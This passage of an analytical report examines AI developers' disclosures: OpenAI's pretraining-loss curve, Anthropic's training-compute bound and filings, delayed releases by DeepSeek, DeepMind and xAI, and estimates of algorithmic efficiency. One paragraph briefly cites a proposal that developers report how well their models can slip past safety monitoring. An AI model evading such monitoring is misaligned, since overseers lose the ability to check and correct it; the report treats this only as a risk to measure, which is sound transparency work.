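The fit has four free parameters: the two slopes, the date of the break and the level at the break. There are at most thirteen points, which is not many for estimating four parameters, and all the evidence for the steep line comes from less than a year of releases. The 2026 fall is much too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the factor of seven is less certain.

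The sevenfold figure also assumes that loss fell steadily before 2026, which it did not. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in roughly a year or less. It then hardly changed for almost three years, according to Mowshowitz, who finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The 2026 pace was much more than seven times that of the flat years, but at most about twice that of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

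Model size further complicates the comparison, because a chart of releases mixes research progress with commercial decisions about size. A company may release a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, and that model's loss will be higher than the company's best methods could achieve. GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models released around the same time, reached 0.876 in February 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same in 2026.

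### Did progress speed up, or did OpenAI catch up?

gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, thinks that public information explains most of the break. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company could then apply its accumulated improvements and a stock of unused computing power in a few quick steps. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another very large training run of three or four months.

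On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI is clearing a backlog, and it will flatten once OpenAI has caught up. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation that others must beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. The flat years after GPT-4 fit this explanation well. They do not rule out the more worrying possibility that AI systems have begun to speed up pretraining research, and both explanations could be true.

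The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, noting that OpenAI admitted it had only a small amount of held-out text. The small sample is probably not a serious problem for the main result. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over 100,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.005. The fall in 2026 is more than twenty times that. Every model was also tested on the same text, so much of the error cancels out when comparing models. However, a small sample could easily be misleading about a difference as small as that between 0.902 and 0.904.

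Ord's second objection is that OpenAI tested its models on code, where loss may have fallen faster than in general because recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of text.

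That weakens the objection, but Ivanov's code came from public sources, while OpenAI's came from its own codebase. If OpenAI now trains on more of that codebase, or on later versions of the same files, its newer models would have an advantage on the test even if OpenAI kept the exact sample out of training. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss what additional data would help, and the competing explanations above suggest several kinds. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. The dates on which pretraining ended would locate the break better than release dates, because a company can hold a finished model for months. Losses from unsuccessful or unreleased models between 2023 and 2025 would show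 whether OpenAI's research had really stalled. OpenAI could release these losses with little harm to its competitive position, since the models are old.

### Equal loss, different ability

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A model may also reason at length before it answers. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of either, and Kaplan used OpenAI's figures to show how much it leaves out.

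He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. Anthropic adds internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Faisal reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
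|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Before late 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year on this scale, so the difference equals about 17 months of progress at that rate, yet it barely appears in OpenAI's loss curve. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score.

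Kaplan concludes that a low loss indicates a minimum level of ability but not a maximum. The maximum matters more to someone watching for danger. A regulator who had only OpenAI's loss figures would have thought that little had changed between GPT-4o and o3.

Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much improvement loss curves generally miss. He fitted a linear model that predicts an open-weight model's score on the public index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the improvement (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%) therefore came without any fall in loss. His sample covers only 18 months, and he is unsure whether the result carries over to closed frontier models.

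Loss and capability scores are more informative together than separately. If scores rise while loss stays flat, the gain probably came from later stages of training. If loss also falls, pretraining has improved. Capability scores are mostly public already or easy for outsiders to measure, so adding a loss figure would help researchers locate the source of progress with little extra burden on the developer. Kaplan also wants developers to report a capability score, how well their models can slip past safety monitoring, and how much faster AI research goes with AI's help. Anthropic had already begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

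### The bound of 10^26

McCandlish's statement about compute was less precise than either loss curve, but it corrected outsiders, who had usually overestimated the training compute of Claude models. Anthropic had corrected one such estimate in 2025, when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger. The 2026 statement covers most of a year's releases, including some that advanced the frontier.

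Correcting an estimate of training compute changes the estimate of algorithmic efficiency by the same factor. Suppose researchers believed that a model took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, but it actually took less than 10^26. Its abilities haven't changed, so its methods and data must be at least three times as efficient as the researchers thought. Kaplan therefore gives more credit to algorithmic progress than to growth in compute. The bound also implies that the final training run cost at most about $140 million, at the prices in section one.

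Because the bound covers only "most" models, a reader can't apply it to a particular model without a list of the ones it covers. The exceptions may be Anthropic's largest models, which a regulator would most want to know about. Whether a model is under the bound also depends on which operations Anthropic counted.

The upper bound suggests that most of a leading company's new models do not exceed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in some American rules. Legislators therefore can't assume that this threshold covers every frontier model. To cover these models, they would need a lower threshold, such as the EU's 10^25, or a different test.

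Any fixed threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. At the rate of improvement in section one, a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to build a model that needed 10^26 two and a half years earlier. But 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million at the same prices, so a lower threshold would also catch many companies nowhere near the frontier.

Anthropic could have named the models that took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which would also have shown that they exceed the European threshold.

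### What rivals learned

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but says the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic also accepted some competitive disadvantage in disclosing its bound on compute.

Much of OpenAI's curve is old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and a rival gains almost nothing today from knowing its loss. The recent points are more sensitive, especially the one for the internal model, which gives rivals an early sign of what OpenAI may release next. OpenAI could have left out that point and kept most of the curve's historical value, but outsiders would then have known less about the models that concern them most.

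The more useful lesson for a rival is that progress in pretraining has not levelled off, and Raschka welcomed the chart as evidence of this from a closed company. A company that was unsure whether to put its next billion dollars into pretraining or reinforcement learning now has a reason to consider pretraining. Anthropic's bound similarly shows that rivals can reach the frontier with less compute than they may have thought, though neither disclosure includes the methods they would need.

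A rival also cannot place itself on either curve, because it does not have the test data. If OpenAI and Anthropic each reported the loss of a few open-weight models on their private samples, others could use those models as reference points for rough comparisons between companies, and nobody would have to release any code. Researchers and regulators would gain more from this than rivals, who can already compare finished products.

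Raschka asks for loss plotted against compute, which is a harder case. Researchers could use the plot to measure algorithmic efficiency directly, but rivals could use it to check whether OpenAI gets more from each unit of compute than they do, and by how much. OpenAI could rescale the compute axis, as it did in its GPT-4 report, but rivals would still learn how fast its training runs were growing.

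Nobody outside the two companies can recalculate the figures. A developer that wanted to appear slower could choose a test set on which its new models do badly. Ivanov notes that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Developers have little incentive to manipulate the figures while they are only for information, but would have more if the figures became limits. Kaplan proposes that auditors inside the companies verify these measurements, including those of models that outsiders cannot use.

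The order of events suggests that a company will disclose more readily after a competitor has done so. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) recorded that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the unredacted version contains loss figures like OpenAI's, though he has no inside knowledge. If he is right, Anthropic published this kind of figure within a month of treating it as too sensitive to release. Mowshowitz had also called on Google to publish its loss figures, but Google can study both curves without publishing its own.

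## Training details published months later

Rivals gained almost nothing from the oldest figures on OpenAI's loss curve. Delayed disclosure relies on training details becoming less useful to competitors as they age, but by the time a detail is harmless to publish, it may be too late for some of the people who needed it.

Developers have mostly chosen their own delays. DeepSeek published the training cost of its R1 model months after releasing the model. Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some research papers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has released old versions of its Grok models and promised to release more.

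| Case | What came out | How late | Who set the delay | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cost, chips and training time | About eight months | DeepSeek and a journal's peer review | Whether the cost fits the chip time |
| Google DeepMind | Some generative AI papers | Reportedly up to six months | Google | The published method, but not the length of the hold |
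| Grok-1 | Weights | Four and a half months | xAI | The model's size and behaviour |
| Grok 2 | Weights | About a year | xAI | The model's size and behaviour |
| Grok 3 | Nothing by July 2026 | Promised for a year after launch | xAI | Nothing |

### The cost of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Anyone could download its weights, which are the numbers set by training. A paper explained how DeepSeek had trained the model but gave no cost or hardware figures. DeepSeek supplied those figures during peer review at the journal *Nature*, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, and *Nature* published the revised paper on 17 September.

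Training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model it was built from, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek-R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives the training times as about 198 hours for R1-Zero, a preliminary version, and 80 hours for R1 itself. (It also gives the number of chips as 648, which looks like a garbled "64×8".) With 512 chips, that makes about 142,000 chip-hours, which would cost $285,000 at $2 an hour. The published total is only about $9,000 higher, so it can't include salaries or much failed work.

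Outsiders could also revisit Casper and colleagues' objection that DeepSeek had left R1's cost out of its total for V3. If the version of R1 that V3 learned from cost about as much as the one described in *Nature*, including that cost would raise V3's total by only 5%.

Journal reviewers can check whether such figures are consistent, but they do not audit a company's bills. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. But another researcher, writing in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, questioned the cost claims and called for independent audits and structured documentation of training data.

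DeepSeek published its method and weights before its training cost, although a rival could do far more with the method. Delaying the cost figure therefore protected very little. The figure would have been more useful in January. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that investors sold technology shares that month because they feared cheap Chinese models threatened companies such as Nvidia.

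### Google DeepMind's hold on papers

In early April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report, which also says that researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

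Accounts of the report differ slightly. Slashdot's quotation makes six months sound like a standard wait, while ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes it as a maximum that applied to some papers and adds that Google blocked others entirely. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because a delayed paper looks like any other. Google could solve this by printing on each paper the date the work was finished.

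The hold also appears to cover evidence of models' weaknesses. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Keeping a new training method from rivals for six months is a normal commercial choice, but withholding evidence of a weakness is harder to defend because people need to know about it while they are using the model.

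### xAI's old models and new promises

The first users got access to Grok-1 on 3 November 2023, and xAI released the weights on 17 March 2024, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. The model has 314 billion parameters and uses about a quarter of them on any one token. In *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, Willison (2024) complained that the only description of its training data was "a large amount of text data".

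Outsiders can't calculate Grok-1's training compute without knowing how many tokens xAI trained it on. At six operations per active parameter, training took about 4.7×10^11 FLOP per token. The total would be 4.7×10^23 FLOP for a trillion tokens and ten times that for ten trillion. Outsiders with the weights could run the model, study its design and test its behaviour, but they couldn't tell how much compute or what data xAI had used to train it.

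xAI released its next set of weights in August 2025. Musk called the model Grok 2.5, while xAI's *Grok 2* page describes it as a model that the company trained and used in 2024. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code, paper, hardware details or description of the data. This is common for open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable ones and found that none came with its full data recipe.

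Musk also wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports. Alomar (2025), in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, misread this as the launch date of a product that had been available since February. When the six months ran out, someone asked Musk whether xAI would still release the model, and he answered "Yes". He had only repeated the pledge, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described this as fulfilling it. xAI had still not released the weights in July, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, which summarizes a Reddit discussion and is not strong evidence.

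By then Musk had also promised, in May 2026, that xAI would release the weights of the model behind Grok 4.2 by the end of the year. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5-T V9-Medium Model* reports that he also gave the model's size, half a trillion parameters, and said that its training data had serious gaps. He disclosed the size while the model was still xAI's current one, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now usually keep that figure secret.

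### How fast a method ages

A delay protects a method if rivals have something better by the time it comes out. The rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They first placed all the models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that capability depends on compute as follows:

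C = k × ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, b is the quality of the methods and data, and k is the gain in capability from each unit increase in the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

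At that rate, a developer using methods t years old needs 6^t times as much compute as one using the latest methods. The last column of the table applies this to the invented model from section one, which cost about $42 million to train.

| Age of the methods | Compute needed at 1.9-fold a year | At sixfold a year | At ninefold a year | Cost of the invented model, at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
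| Six months | 1.4 times | 2.4 times | 3 times | $103 million |
| One year | 1.9 times | 6 times | 9 times | $250 million |
| Two years | 3.5 times | 36 times | 81 times | $1.5 billion |

Ho and colleagues found the ninefold rate when they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones. The slowest rate, 1.9-fold a year, comes from small-scale experiments by Patel and Han, in which the savings from data and model recipes multiply to about 44-fold over six years. That estimate covers only public methods and pretraining, so it is probably too low for the frontier.

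The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold improvement a year, depending on which Llama family they used to estimate k. At fiftyfold, a six-month-old method would need seven times as much compute as a current one. The rate may also depend on model size, but they did not have enough data to test this.

Even at these multiples, a rich rival could pay $250 million to match a $42 million model. The disadvantage can also be expressed in time. Frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year on the same scale, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 units a year. A rival with as much compute as the leader but methods a year old would therefore be about six and a half months behind. If Google's rivals had as many chips as Google and learned everything from its papers, a six-month hold on those papers would keep them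 about three months behind.

### How far open-weight models trail

In practice, every rival learns some things from sources other than papers. Developers of open-weight models are a useful test case because outsiders can date their releases and measure what the models can do.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first scoring at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. The best open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it.

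Other estimates are similar. Mozilla puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI. In June 2026, Dborin (2026) noted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the gap on one prominent index was shrinking and would reach zero on 3 December 2026 if the trend continued. He didn't believe the prediction, because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured the gap on that day, using a different index from the same company, and it was still three months.

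In Ho and colleagues' formula, having a tenth of the leader's compute lowers an open-weight developer's capability by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is about eight months of progress. Using methods that are six months old would set it back another three months, so it should be nearly a year behind. The actual gap is less than half of that for most of these open-weight models. Their developers must have more than a tenth of the leader's compute or newer methods than they could get from papers published six months late. They do their own research, hire people from other companies, and can train on the outputs of closed models.

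A year's delay therefore seems long enough to make a typical method almost useless to the best open-weight developers. This assumes that models with the same score were made with equally good methods, which isn't always true. The gap may also be larger than it looks because, as Raschka notes, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Other closed developers may need even less time to catch up. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data came from several companies and were within 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress.

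### Old ideas that rivals still lack

The calculation does not work for single ideas. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. At a sixfold efficiency gain each year, a nine-year-old method should need about ten million times the compute of a current one, yet developers still build frontier models on transformers. A current DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

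The sixfold figure covers everything developers have learned in a year, but a rival may lack only part of that knowledge. Suppose a year of progress consists of ten ideas that each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.2, for a combined factor of about 6.2. A rival that has found nine of them needs 1.2 times the leader's compute. If the leader publishes the tenth idea two years later and the rival still hasn't found it, the rival saves 17% of its compute, the same share it would have saved if the leader had published immediately.

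An idea keeps its full value until a rival finds it or something replaces it. If a rival has an even chance of finding an idea in any six-month period, there is a 25% chance that it still lacks the idea after a year and a 6% chance after two. A developer often cannot tell which of its ideas a rival still lacks after two years, although it can look for signs of them in the rival's papers and models.

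A rival also can't make up for lacking some techniques by buying more chips. Patel and Han argue that much of the research on model design has been valuable because it made very large training runs possible. Without it, training becomes unstable or the chips run out of memory. They also found that gains from better data and from better model recipes were mostly independent, so a rival could benefit from an old data-filtering method even if everything else about its model were different.

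### What happens when investors copy late data

US investment rules also allow delayed disclosure. Managers of large share portfolios must publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The public may therefore learn of a purchase 45 days later if it was made on the last day of the quarter, and about 135 days later if it was made on the first.

Frank, Poterba and colleagues (2004), in *Copycat Funds*, calculated what imaginary funds would have earned in the 1990s by buying the holdings of real, expensive mutual funds as soon as they became public. At the time, mutual funds had to publish their holdings only every six months. The real funds did better before expenses, but after expenses the copies did about as well and possibly better, because copiers do not pay for research. A 2004 rule change required mutual funds to publish every quarter. Verbeek and Wang (2013), in *Better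 than the Original?*, found that copies did better relative to the originals after the change.

Investment managers can ask the US regulator for permission to keep particular holdings confidential for longer. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) found that these holdings performed unusually well for up to twelve months, about eight times the normal 45-day disclosure delay. The managers chose which holdings to hide, so these were probably some of their best ideas.

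Copying is therefore worthwhile even with old data, and more so when data is published more often. The most valuable information also stays useful much longer than average. The same is probably true of training methods, although copying harms the original owner differently. A copier who buys the same shares raises their price for a manager who is still buying. When a rival copies a training method, the method still works as well for its inventor, but the rival can use it to compete for the same customers.

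### What delay costs accountability

Some uses of training information have deadlines, and a delay that is harmless for one can make the information useless for another.

| Use | When the information is needed | Effect of a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to test a model or stop its release | Before release | The decision has already been made |
| Applying duties that begin at a compute threshold | Within weeks | The duties go unenforced for months |
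| Choosing a model or warning its users | At release | Many people have already come to rely on it |
| Noticing a change in the pace of progress | Within a few months | Governments lose time to respond |
| Checking a company's earlier statements | Within a year or two | Little harm |
| Studying long trends | Within several years | Almost none |

Even a short delay matters when the information is due at release. Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card, a six-page document describing the model and its safety tests. British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside testing, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5 with no model card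 or safety results, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page describes a database of more than 3,700 models going back to 1950. If a researcher fits a growth trend to ten yearly figures, and a one-year delay leaves out the last one, the standard error of the growth rate is only about 17% larger, assuming the figures are equally scattered around the trend in both cases.

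The missing year matters far more if the trend has just changed, because all the evidence for the change is in the newest figures. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss sped up around February 2026, but the public learned of it only in November. Benchmark scores can reveal such a change sooner. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling in the pace of progress showed up within two or three months under realistic conditions, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. Training figures could help researchers tell a real acceleration from a false alarm, but not if the figures are a year old.

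How long a developer can reasonably delay publication depends on the kind of information as well as its age. Publishing R1's training cost in January 2025 would have given rivals very little beyond what they could learn from the weights and the paper, so there was no good reason to wait. Evidence from open-weight models suggests that a year's delay is reasonable for a new training method. The developer can share the method in confidence with a regulator that needs it sooner, for example to judge whether a model is safe to release.

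### Fixed delays and delays a developer can extend

Musk's promise about Grok 3 could slip because only xAI controlled the date. Outsiders could not tell whether the company was a few weeks late or had given up on the release. If the law had set the date, as it does for publicly listed companies' accounts, they would have known on the day that xAI had missed the deadline.

A fixed date also stops a developer from publishing good results sooner than bad ones. If Google can hold papers for as long as it likes, and more often holds those with embarrassing results, the papers it publishes will make its models look better than they are. Readers can't correct for this by waiting six months if some papers never appear. If every paper came out exactly six months after the work was finished, readers would get the results late, but the delay would not bias which results they saw.

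A fixed publication date also forces developers to reveal the rare old idea that rivals still lack. US rules on share portfolios deal with the same problem by allowing exceptions. A manager who wants to keep a holding confidential must apply to the regulator and explain why, and can request at most a year at a time. When the confidential period ends, the manager discloses the holding in an amended report.

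AI developers could have a similar arrangement. A developer would publish its methods after a year unless it persuaded a regulator that a particular method was still unknown to rivals or dangerous to release. The public notice could list one item about data filtering as withheld until a certain date, without describing the filter. The regulator would need enough technical staff to judge such requests, since developers have a strong incentive to claim that all their old methods are still secret.

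## What company accounts reveal about compute

Listed companies must publish their accounts by fixed dates. The figures are totals for the whole business, and investors can sue if they are false. Before listing its shares, a company publishes a prospectus that includes its recent accounts. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai did this before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic followed in the United States in October. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating cost, so its accounts contain some of the best public evidence of how much it uses.

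### The three filings

MiniMax and Z.ai reported their compute spending on research and development (R&D) separately from their compute spending on inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI collected the figures below, in millions of dollars, from the two companies' prospectuses and, for Anthropic, from press reports.

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
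|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 | 4,500 |
| R&D compute | 142 | 183 | 4,100 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 | 2,700 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 | 2,900, including other costs |
| Other | 86 | 48 | |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 | 9,700 |

The Anthropic column is the weakest, and Epoch AI calls its estimates there somewhat speculative. Journalists had reported a gross margin of 40%, so Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic spent the other 60% of its revenue, $2.7 billion, on inference.

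Anthropic's own filing has firmer totals. Compute and infrastructure cost $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Of the 2026 total, $5.6 billion came in the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. The third-quarter cost was nearly $10 billion, roughly triple the first quarter's.

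Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent regulators a confidential draft. The public version of 26 October had accounts up to the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The second-quarter figures therefore came out 118 days after the quarter ended, and the third-quarter figures 33 days after. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter by leaving it out of the October version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company could not prepare accounts to the required standard in the 26 days between the end of the quarter and that filing.

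The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that neither the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nor any other regulator has passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy. The third-quarter accounts are also unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The accounts are still credible because investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material false statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Suppliers' accounts provide a further check. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic's contract to rent compute from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month became public through SpaceX's own filing.

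According to the filing, Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion with Google's cloud business. The contracts run for up to twenty years, so the total can't be converted into capacity for a particular year, but it shows that Anthropic expects to keep growing.

### From R&D spending to final training runs

R&D compute covers final training runs, experiments, generating synthetic data, and training models that the developer never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the Hong Kong prospectuses to estimate how much goes to final runs.

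They took R&D compute spending for the latest twelve months they could cover. They then listed the models each company released in a twelve-month window starting one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development some time before releasing it. If a company's spending triples every year, an error of one quarter in this matching would change the result by about 30%.

Next they took the training compute of each model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range if the developer had published too little. They converted it to dollars with this formula:

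Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed the Nvidia H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations a second. They put utilisation (U in the European Commission's formula) at 15% to 35% for pretraining, and the price per chip at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Training a model with 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, and between $1.2 million and $5.6 million across the two ranges.

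To combine these uncertainties, they ran 50,000 simulations, each applying the same randomly drawn utilisation and price to every model. They then divided the cost of the final runs by R&D compute spending. The last column below converts the resulting shares back into dollars.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
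| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The OpenAI row comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, not filed accounts. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, that estimate put total compute spending at about $7 billion, including $2 billion for inference.

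Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three shares as wide. The largest uncertainty is the cost of training MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, the share would be close to half. The conclusion that final runs are a minority of spending is much safer for OpenAI. It would be wrong only if the estimated cost of OpenAI's final runs were five times too low.

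Some of the inputs are also inconsistent or incomplete. Epoch AI gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for nine months on one page and $141 million for twelve months on another, even though the twelve months include the nine. Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside suppliers, so it omits any chips the company owns. For reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, Denain and Wu's main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. The lower range would make that stage about three times as expensive.

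The shares measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often, because jobs fail and chips wait between runs. If final runs used chips twice as efficiently as experiments, final runs that took 10% of spending would account for 18% of operations.

### How fast spending is growing

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $40 billion on an annualised basis in the third quarter of 2026. That is growth of about 4.2-fold a year, measured from the middle of 2023 to the middle of that quarter.

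Growth in spending can differ from growth in compute. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 while its electrical capacity tripled, because newer chips do more work with each unit of power. Higher prices can have the opposite effect, making spending grow faster than compute. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its loss that quarter mainly to $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than long-term supply. If it paid double for that compute and bought none on such terms in the second quarter, its spending would have risen by 79% between the two quarters, but its compute by only 34%.

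### One model inside a ten-billion-dollar quarter

At the prices in section one, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending would have paid for about 70 such runs. An outsider who knew only the total could not tell whether Anthropic had done ten of these runs, one or none, and so could not use the accounts to decide whether a model had crossed a legal threshold.

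The total is more informative when combined with Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Even ten such models would have cost at most $1.4 billion, about 7% of what the company spent on compute in the first nine months of the year. Most of the money must have gone to serving customers, running experiments or training the few models that the statement doesn't cover, but the accounts can't show how much went to each.

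A model-by-model estimate still depends on outsiders' figures for training compute. Anthropic said in December that such figures had typically been too high for its own models. If they were three times too high, a share calculated by Denain and Wu's method would be too.

Anthropic has voluntarily published some of the missing detail. Safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, and research done by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Outsiders can use the company's accounts to convert these percentages into rough dollar amounts. If half of third-quarter compute spending went on R&D and the July share was typical, safety work used about $300 million of compute in the quarter. But that week may not have been typical, and Anthropic chose which week to publish.

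### Who uses the world's AI chips

For companies that publish less, outsiders have to combine several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. It measures compute in multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
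|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.7 |
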